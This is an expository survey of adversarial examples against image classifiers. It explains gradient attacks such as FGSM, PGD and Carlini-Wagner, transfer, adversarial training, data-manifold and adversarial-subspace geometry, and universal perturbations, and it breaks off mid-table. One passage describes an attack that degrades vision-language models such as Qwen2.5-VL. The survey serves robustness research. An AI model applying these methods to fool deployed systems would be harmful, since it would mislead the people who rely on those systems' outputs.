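# Adversarial subspaces and the data manifold as explanations of why convolutional networks are easily fooled

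## Adversarial examples, convolutional networks and the geometry of images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, labelled correctly, and altered them until it labelled them all as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. The researchers coined the term "adversarial examples" and made them for every network they studied.

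Researchers still disagree about why convolutional networks are so easily fooled. One geometric explanation is that misclassified inputs fill connected, high-dimensional regions around each image, called adversarial subspaces. Another is that natural images lie on or near a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that attacks push images off it. Rival explanations start from other ideas, such as features that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse. Thinking of an image as a point in space makes all of these easier to follow.

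### Images as points, networks as maps of the space

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The number of dimensions is called the ambient dimension, written n. Most experiments use one of a few public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, n = 784), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, n = 3,072) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes, n = 150,528 at the usual size).

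A convolutional network turns such a point into a label in stages. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that often covers 3 by 3 pixels. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value by the matching weight and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position with the same weights, so a filter that detects vertical edges in one corner detects them across the whole image. The sums form a new grid, and a layer produces one grid for each of its filters. The network then applies a non-linear function to each value, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block.

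Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a typical small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. It has two convolutional layers of 64 filters, a pooling layer, two convolutional layers of 128 filters and another pooling layer. Two fully connected layers of 256 units follow and act as the classifier. The final layer outputs one score (logit) per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

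The network thus divides the n-dimensional space into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two top scores tie and the answer switches from one class to another. It is generally a surface of n − 1 dimensions, so in a plane it would be a line or a curve.

### The formal definition

Let x be an image whose correct class is c*, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the network gives to class c. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the standard definition. A perturbation δ is a successful attack if

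argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first condition means the network's top answer for the changed image is wrong. The second keeps the size of the change within a perturbation budget, ε. A targeted attack is stricter because the wrong answer must be the class the attacker chose.

The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, regardless of how many coordinates change. The allowed changes therefore form a ball around the image under L2 and a box under L∞.

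Changes to CIFAR-10 images are usually limited to 8/255 in L∞, which lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. If all 3,072 values move that far, the L2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A common L2 limit is only 0.5, but an attacker may use all of it on one value and move that value halfway across the brightness range. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

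The direction of a change matters a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Three attacks

The attacks that recur in this literature assume full access to the network. They use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel brightens.

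*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). This takes little computation, but it does not find the smallest change that fools the network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and if a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that uses only gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark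 attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, without a fixed limit on its size. In its L2 form it minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f measures how far the target class's logit falls short of the highest rival logit, and searches for a small constant c that still produces the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded against it every time.

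### Transfer and adversarial training

An adversarial example made against one network often fools another, which is called transfer. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting examples against a target whose weights are secret. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained a small network without convolution on each. Changes made against one network raised the other's error only to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. So the two networks were vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions, although they had no training images in common.

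The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, and the error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at larger budgets had no resistance to PGD, and they used PGD in training instead. They wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

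min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The inner part finds the worst change for each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those changed images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

That second figure estimates robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run together.

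Progress since then has been partial. In April 2026 RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, listed an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 44.04% under attack, and the best entry, from 2024, reached 73.71%. That entry was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

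| Benchmark | Budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The two figures from Bunzel may be a little high. Both are for models with an add-on called MeanSparse, and on the other two benchmarks a further attack lowered the AutoAttack scores of MeanSparse models by between two and just over three points. Work on these benchmarks continues, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a small network and a training method that needs little compute. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

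### The manifold hypothesis

Almost every point in the space of images looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space.

A curve drawn on a sheet of paper illustrates the terms. The sheet has two dimensions, so n = 2, but a point confined to the curve can only move back and forth, so the curve's intrinsic dimension, k, is 1. At any point on the curve, the tangent direction runs along it and the normal direction is perpendicular to it. The codimension, n − k, is the number of independent normal directions, which is 1 here. A thread hanging in a room also has k = 1, but its codimension is 2 because the room has three dimensions. Because a curve bends, a straight step along the tangent leaves it slightly. On a circle of radius R, a small step of length t along the tangent ends about t²/(2R) from the circle,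 while a step of the same length along the normal ends t away.

For images, a tangent direction might be a gradual change in brightness or contrast, which turns one plausible photograph into another. A normal direction might be a faint speckle that no camera would produce. An on-manifold perturbation keeps the image on the data manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it off the manifold.

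Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial. They repeat two observations in its favour from a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Each image has close neighbours reachable through small transformations, and random pixels hardly ever make a meaningful picture. They then estimate k for several datasets. On a surface of dimension k, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power k, so they can estimate k from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. The estimate depends somewhat on how many neighbours they use, and the ranges below cover 3 to 20.

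| Dataset | Ambient dimension (n) | Estimated intrinsic dimension (k) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 to 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

These numbers are rough, and probably low. Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial images from a generator whose number of free inputs they could set. With 10 free inputs the estimates were near 10, but with 64 or 128 they levelled off at about 32 or below. They also added random noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, so the data had at least 256 dimensions, but the estimates were only 20 to 28. Other estimators gave values for CIFAR-10 from 7 to 96. The true figure could well be in the hundreds. Even then, more than 2,000 of the 3,072 directions at a CIFAR-10 image would be normal directions, and the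 arguments about the data manifold mostly depend only on the codimension being large.

Salvatore and colleagues compared the natural images in a class with all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to that class. By one measure, the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class had an effective dimension of about 10, while an ordinary network's region for the same class had an effective dimension of about 3,060.

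### Two early explanations: pockets and linearity

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which lie close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to any number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a toy classifier that assigns a number to the class "+" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the rule would pass any random test as a detector of positive numbers, even though its errors lie arbitrarily close to every point. Tanay and Griffin asked why a trained network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the strong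 non-linearity of deep networks as an explanation.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, that networks are too linear. If a unit computes a weighted sum w · x, a perturbation η changes the sum by w · η. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the change is largest when every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight. If the n weights have average size m, the sum then grows by εmn, so the combined effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same. Random noise mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size m and each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change is εm√n, about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

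Their main evidence was the success of FGSM, which treats the loss as linear around each image. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images, it gave a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 an error rate of 87.15%. A purely linear classifier on MNIST had an error rate of 99.9% at ε = 0.25, so neither depth nor non-linearity is necessary for the problem. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which isolated pockets do not explain. On this account, networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and so are vulnerable in similar directions. When a deep MNIST network and a linear classifier both misclassified an example made against the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

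The linear account is not strictly true, because a network built from ReLU units is only piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear pieces along straight lines through the space of images. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different pieces, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. But the network's output can still be close to linear along a line that crosses many pieces, if its slope changes only a little at each crossing. Carlini and Wagner followed the target class's logit along the line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. FGSM requires only approximate linearity, which is consistent with both results.

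Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that if direction is what matters, any large enough change that points partly along the gradient should fool the network, and errors should fill broad, continuous regions. They moved a handwritten 4 step by step along its FGSM direction and recorded the network's scores. The network gave stable wrong answers over a wide range of ε and the right answer only in a narrow range around the original image.

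## What an adversarial subspace is and how large it is

The experiment with the handwritten 4 followed only one direction. Other directions may lead to errors just as quickly, and the number of such directions is one measure of how vulnerable an image is. Researchers use the term "adversarial subspace" when discussing these directions, but in three different senses.

In the broadest sense, an adversarial subspace is a region of error. According to *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), a connected region surrounds each adversarial example, and every point in it misleads the classifier in a similar way. They apply the idea to the space of images and to the activity of a network's hidden layers. Such a region is not a subspace in the strict sense of linear algebra, where a subspace is flat and extends without limit.

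The term "adversarial subspace" can also mean a span of directions at one image. Researchers look for mutually orthogonal perturbations of the image that each reach the decision boundary within a short distance. The number they find is the dimension of the span.

Other papers use the term for a shared adversarial subspace, a small set of directions that fool a network on many different images. Finding adversarial subspaces at single images does not show that a shared one exists, because a network could have 50 vulnerable directions at every image and none in common.

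### Four properties of the region

Ma and colleagues drew up a list of what researchers then knew about regions of error:

- they have low probability, so natural images almost never fall inside them;
- they are contiguous and extend in many dimensions;
- they lie off the data manifold, but close to it;
- their distribution of classes differs from that of the nearest part of the data manifold.

The idea that these regions have low probability comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who described them as "pockets". The idea that they span many dimensions comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued against pockets. Ma and colleagues took the claim that the regions lie off the data manifold from Tanay and Griffin. This claim is the most disputed, and it has a clear meaning only if the manifold hypothesis holds. The claim about classes nearly restates the definition of an adversarial example,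 since a small step away from a picture of a cat leads to inputs that the network classifies as something else. Ma and colleagues' own contribution was a way to recognise these regions by local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of dimension based on the distances from a point to its neighbours.

An adversarial region can extend in dozens of dimensions even though random sampling almost never hits it. The method researchers first used to count those dimensions shows how this is possible.

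### Counting directions around one image

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) treats counting orthogonal adversarial directions as a geometry problem. Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image, and suppose the network errs once the loss has risen by γ. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation r raises it by about g · r, so r fools the network when g · r ≥ γ. The problem is then to find the largest set of orthogonal vectors of length at most ε that meet this condition.

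Pythagoras's theorem sets the limit. The squared components of g along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than ‖g‖², and each successful vector uses up at least (γ/ε)² of that total. The largest possible number, k, is therefore

k = (ε‖g‖ / γ)²,

rounded down, and never more than the ambient dimension. An attacker reaches this number by tilting all k vectors at the same angle to the gradient. The three edges that meet at a corner of a cube are an example: they are orthogonal to each other and make equal angles with the cube's diagonal.

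A step along the gradient reaches the boundary after a distance ρ = γ/‖g‖, so the formula is equivalent to k = (ε/ρ)². A budget of twice this distance gives 4 directions, and five times this distance gives 25. As long as the loss is close to linear, the count describes how far the budget reaches past the boundary, but it does not explain why the boundary is so near.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to MNIST with an L2 budget of 5. They did not know γ in advance, so they tried several values and kept the one for which the most perturbations fooled the network. They also tested how many of these fooled a second network, and whether random points in the span also fooled it.

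| MNIST networks | Orthogonal directions found (average) | Directions that also fool a second network | Random points in the span that fool the first network | Random points that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The paper's summary gives a dimension of about 25, but that figure is for directions that transfer between fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, the dimension was just over 2. The perturbations allowed were also large. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the change Szegedy and colleagues had used to reduce accuracy to zero.

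By the formula, a flat boundary 0.75 away would produce the 44 directions at a budget of 5. A perturbation of length 5 in a random direction would cross that boundary only about once in 80,000 tries, because in 784 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The region can therefore extend in dozens of chosen directions and still fill a negligible share of the space around the image.

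*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar count for ImageNet, based on a search for up to 100 orthogonal adversarial directions at each of 500 correctly classified images under an L∞ budget. For an ordinary Inception v3 network, the search found more than 50 directions at 30% of the images. For an adversarially trained version at the larger budgets, it found no adversarial direction along the gradient at about 80% of the images, but 90 or more directions at most of the others. The likely reason is gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide for an attacker but leaves errors nearby. A low count may therefore mean only that the search failed.

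### Directions that require a curved boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, object to how Tramèr and colleagues counted dimensions. Tramèr and colleagues clipped each perturbed image to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1 before passing it to the network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one of these limits, so clipping changes the perturbation's direction. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of vectors was still exactly orthogonal after clipping. They conclude that the published dimensions refer to ill-defined subspaces. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the regions are small, because vectors can be linearly independent without being orthogonal.

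Their own search stays within the valid pixel range. It looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one orthogonal to that, and so on. They ran it on two large convolutional designs for CIFAR-10, each with and without adversarial training. They stopped the search after finding 50 such directions for each of the 100 test images, so the true number is at least 50. The next table shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation grows along the closest and tenth-closest directions.

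| L2 length of the change | Ordinary training, closest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, closest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

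At a length of 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, perturbations in all ten of the closest directions fool the ordinary network on every image. Adversarial training considerably increases the distance needed to fool the network, more so for the tenth direction than for the closest.

Errors along 50 axes could still lie in 50 separate pockets. To test this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each span and measured the distance to the boundary along them. The distance grew smoothly and less than proportionally as they added dimensions, which they take as evidence against isolated pockets. However, they recorded only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which could leave out up to 60% of the directions they drew for the ordinary network. In a minority of cases, the boundary was also much farther away between the axes than along them. The size of the span also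 depends on the data. On MNIST, the same search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

These directions are stronger evidence than those of Tramèr and colleagues, because a flat boundary could not produce them. Tramèr and colleagues tilted all their vectors towards one gradient, and a single flat boundary yields any number of such vectors if the budget is large enough. Paiton and colleagues began their search with the direction perpendicular to the nearest boundary. Every later direction is orthogonal to the first, so if that boundary were flat, the direction would run parallel to it and never meet it. Boundaries with other classes can add directions, but a linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent ones, so an exact search would stop at nine. The real search is approximate, but it found 50 directions, far more than nine, so the boundaries must bend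 around the image.

Direct measurements of curvature are consistent with this. The researchers made them on networks trained with a smooth activation function, since ReLU units have no usable second derivative. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it curved more sharply within adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, and changing the training method affected curvature much more than changing the architecture did.

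The number nine also appears in the work of Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, who assessed vulnerability without searching for the boundary. They asked how much a small change η alters the network's whole list of class probabilities. They measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and for small changes it is approximately

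½ ηᵀ G η, with G = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss computed with i as the correct class. G is the Fisher information matrix. A small step changes the output most along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. The other eigenvectors are orthogonal to it, and each eigenvalue indicates how vulnerable the network is along its eigenvector. Zhao and colleagues used this to build an attack that takes one step along the top eigenvector and reverses the step if the loss falls.

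G contains one gradient per class, and these sum to zero when weighted by the class probabilities, so with ten classes at most nine eigenvalues can be greater than zero. At a CIFAR-10 image, the other 3,063 directions have no effect on the output to this order of approximation. This is consistent with the 50 directions of Paiton and colleagues because the matrix describes the network only at the image, and a boundary some distance away can curve into directions that have no effect there.

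### What the count explains about transfer

Tramèr and colleagues counted dimensions to explain transfer. If two networks each have a region of error around the same image, the regions are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions. The fully connected networks fit this account well, since more than half of the 44 directions fooled both. The convolutional networks fit it less well, because a single step along the gradient transferred in 68% of cases even though only about two orthogonal directions did. Most of the transfer therefore seems to have come from very few directions.

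The distance between the two networks' boundaries gives a more direct explanation. For a pair of MNIST networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. When the target was an adversarially trained network, the gap was 0.63. Even then, the two distances added up to 2.27, well below the attack budget of 5, so a typical attack went past both boundaries. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, both much simpler classifiers, also had boundaries close to the network's. The boundaries were also close in random directions and in the direction of images from other classes. Learning the same task therefore generally produces similar boundaries, which helps an attack on one model fool another.

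Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which a linear and a quadratic model were both accurate and easily fooled, but adversarial examples did not transfer between them.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

So far the attacker could change the image in any way within the budget. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) allowed changes only within a subspace V of the input space X. For each image, they drew V at random, as either a selection of pixel values or the span of orthogonal vectors, and ran PGD inside it. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

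The success rate turned out to depend on a single quantity:

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the number that names the norm. The exponent is therefore 1/2 for an L2 budget and 1 for an L∞ budget. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled ε in this way, the curves for subspaces of very different sizes were almost identical. An attacker with fewer dimensions can make up for the loss with a larger budget. The success rate fell markedly only when V had less than about 10% of the dimensions.

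The rule can be derived from a linear classifier with weights w. The smallest change within V that reaches the decision boundary has a size equal to the classifier's score divided by the q-norm of the part of w that lies in V. If d of the n pixel values are chosen at random, their weights contribute on average a fraction d/n of the sum of |wᵢ|^q. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (d/n)^(1/q).

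Suppose an attacker can perturb a CIFAR-10 image only within V, a random 30-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space. By symmetry, V contains on average 30/3,072 of the squared length of w, so the projection of w onto V is about √(30/3,072), or 0.099, times as long as w. This projection gives the best available direction, but moving along it changes the score only about a tenth as much as moving the same distance along w. If the boundary was 0.1 away in L2, it is now about 1.01 away.

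Restricting an attack to V increases the required perturbation much more under an L∞ budget. If V consists of 30 random pixel values, the perturbation must be 3,072/30, or about 102, times as large. An attack that needed to change all 3,072 values by one brightness step out of 255 would have to change these 30 by about 102 steps each.

Theory had already predicted the L2 rule. *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a 2017 review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, gives the smallest change that fools a network within a random m-dimensional subspace as proportional to √(n/m) times the smallest adversarial change, where n is the input dimension. An ordinary attack has m = n, and random noise has m = 1. For ImageNet, √n is about 388, which helps explain why a network can tolerate a lot of noise and still fail under a tiny adversarial change.

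The rule also accounts for attacks that have no access to the gradient. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) cites SimBA, an attack that succeeded in over 98.6% of cases on ImageNet while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of roughly 150,000. By the L2 rule, this restriction makes the necessary change only nine or ten times larger, and the smallest adversarial changes on ImageNet are so tiny that the larger change is still small. The paper also proves how reliable the projection is for a linear classifier. In the CIFAR-10 example, a random 30-dimensional subspace keeps at least 0.049 of the gradient's length with about 96% probability.

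Godfrey and colleagues think their result supports the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The rule held well on all three networks, except under L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes. For these budgets the exponent is zero, so the formula implies that dim V makes no difference, but the measured success rates followed it less closely. The rule also concerns averages over random subspaces, and Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves much less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. A linear model may therefore predict an attack in a random subspace well and still miss the shape of the boundary where it is closest to the input.

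### Directions shared by many images

An attacker who can choose the subspace does far better than one who picks it at random. For a linear classifier, a single dimension is enough, because the direction of the weight vector w works on every image. The gradient of a deep network changes from image to image, so it was not obvious that any one direction would work on many images.

Universal perturbations showed that some adversarial directions work across many images. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on a large share of a dataset when added to the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea and built such patterns by combining the results of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) note in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs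 Adversaries?* that the patterns are typically much larger than a perturbation made for one image, but also work to some extent on networks with other architectures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues later found that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and curved in a few, and that the curved directions are largely the same for different images. Random vectors from the span of these curved directions served as universal perturbations.

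Jetley and colleagues asked what convolutional networks use these directions for. For each class, they collected points on its boundary, averaged the curvature over them and extracted the most curved and the flattest directions. They then tracked the class scores as they varied how much of each direction's pattern they added to an image. Both adding and subtracting one pattern of streaks made the network classify a CIFAR-10 bird as a frog. The score curves had nearly the same shape for most images, which suggests that the network responds to each pattern largely independently of the rest of the image. This explains why universal perturbations work. If a pattern raises the frog score of every image by about the same amount, adding enough of it will make the network classify most images as frogs.

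Their main experiment tested whether these directions matter for ordinary classification. They projected the images onto a subspace, which removes everything outside it, and measured accuracy. With a fairly small number of the most curved directions, the networks often classified almost as well as with the full image. The flattest directions were nearly useless. Perturbations from several attacks lay mostly in the same curved directions. When the researchers confined DeepFool to subspaces that were little use for classification, it needed much larger changes to fool the networks.

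A defence therefore cannot simply delete the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images from 227 to 100 pixels a side, then enlarged them before passing them to AlexNet. Perturbations made for the original network now changed its answer on 41.65% of images instead of 100%, and the resizing alone caused some of those changes. But accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations ten times as large changed the answer on 88.30% of images, though their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm.

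Part of this link between accuracy and vulnerability is true almost by definition, because a network can use a direction only if its scores change along it, and an attacker needs the same change. The experiments also show that the useful directions are few and that most images share them, although the network could in principle have used different directions for each image.

Dohmatob and colleagues turned this into a general condition for a shared subspace. They call a subspace V adversarially viable if, for most images, projecting the gradient onto V preserves at least a fraction α of its length. For classifiers with smoothly varying gradients, they proved a lower limit on the share of images for which an attacker can fool the classifier with a perturbation in V. The limit rises with α, the perturbation budget and the share of images close to the decision boundary. A random k-dimensional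 subspace of an n-dimensional input space meets the condition with an α of about √(k/n), which is 0.099 in the CIFAR-10 example.

A better choice of V is the subspace spanned by the directions in which the gradients are most concentrated. The attacker computes the gradient direction at many images and takes the k main directions of their covariance matrix. If these account for 90% of the total variance, then by the theorem at least 87% of images have gradients with at least half their length in V. For those images, if the boundary is roughly flat, an attack inside V needs to be about twice as large as an unrestricted one, rather than ten times as large. A universal perturbation is the case k = 1. The proofs cover classifiers with two classes, and the condition is useful only if the gradients are concentrated. The theory does not explain this concentration, but anyone can measure it for a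 given network.

Liu and Canu (2025) observe in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* that research on shared directions is still less common than research on single images. Some recent work examines hidden layers instead of pixels. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images: Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. These are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and rely on large weight matrices. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into orthogonal input directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks each one. The directions that shrink most form the "bottom subspace", and little of the information in it reaches the next layer.

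They found that ordinary attacks tend to move a model's hidden activity towards these bottom subspaces, although this isn't part of the attacks' objective. When they made it an explicit goal, their attack degraded the models' image descriptions more than six existing attacks did. By a measure of similarity in meaning, the advantage over the best of the six was 7.9% to 19.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, but at most 0.8% for Gemma-3. Qwen2.5-VL also had the largest share of directions that its matrices almost erase, which fits the explanation, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

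A network responds strongly to adversarial directions in pixel space, whereas the bottom directions in this study lie inside the model and have almost no effect on the next layer. The two findings are compatible, because a small change to the pixels can have a large effect by moving the image's internal representation into directions that barely affect the next layer. But a bottom subspace is determined by the weights alone, and its dimension does not indicate how many directions at a given image lead to errors.

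## Why a boundary can pass close to correctly classified images

Counting adversarial directions does not explain why the decision boundary lies so close to correctly classified images in the first place. The off-manifold argument offers an explanation, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural images vary in far fewer directions than pixel space has.
2. Training fixes the classifier's behaviour only in the directions in which the training images vary.
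3. The trained classifier still responds to changes in the other directions.
4. A small step in those other directions can therefore take an image across the boundary, although it brings the image no closer to any real picture of another class.

The low estimates of intrinsic dimension support the first premise, and so does a simpler measurement in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023). The paper uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which a dataset varies most. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions hold 90% and 153 hold 95%. Most of the remaining directions have small but nonzero variance.

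The second premise is true because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training images. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* that if you add to the classifier's output any function that equals zero everywhere on the data manifold, the training loss and test accuracy stay unchanged, but robustness can change completely. Collecting more natural images may not help much, because they lie on the same manifold.

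Only the third premise is in doubt, since it does not follow from the other two. A classifier could be constant in every unused direction, and then no purely off-manifold change would fool it. The conclusion also requires the classifier to respond strongly to changes in those directions. If the boundary is roughly flat, its distance from an image is the classifier's score divided by the slope of that score, so the slope in the unused directions must be large compared with the score.

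### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin worked out the argument for linear classifiers. Suppose the data consist of two points in a plane, (1, 0) in one class and (−1, 0) in the other, and the classifier is sign(x₁ + t·x₂). The data vary only along x₁. Since x₂ is zero for both points, the value of t has no effect on accuracy. It does affect the distance from each point to the boundary, which is

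1/√(1 + t²).

At t = 0 the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the points, at a distance of 1 from each. At t = 10 the boundary has turned by about 84 degrees and passes within 0.1 of both points. The shortest attack on (1, 0) is then a step of about (−0.01, −0.1), which is almost perpendicular to the line that contains the data.

Many small weights on useless coordinates can have the same effect as a single weight of 10. Suppose there are 3,000 such coordinates, each with a weight of 0.2. The squared length of the weight vector is 1 + 3,000 × 0.04 = 121, so the distance to the boundary is 1/√121, or about 0.09.

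| Weights in unused directions | Length of the weight vector | Distance to the boundary | Share of the shortest attack's squared length that is off the data line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0% |
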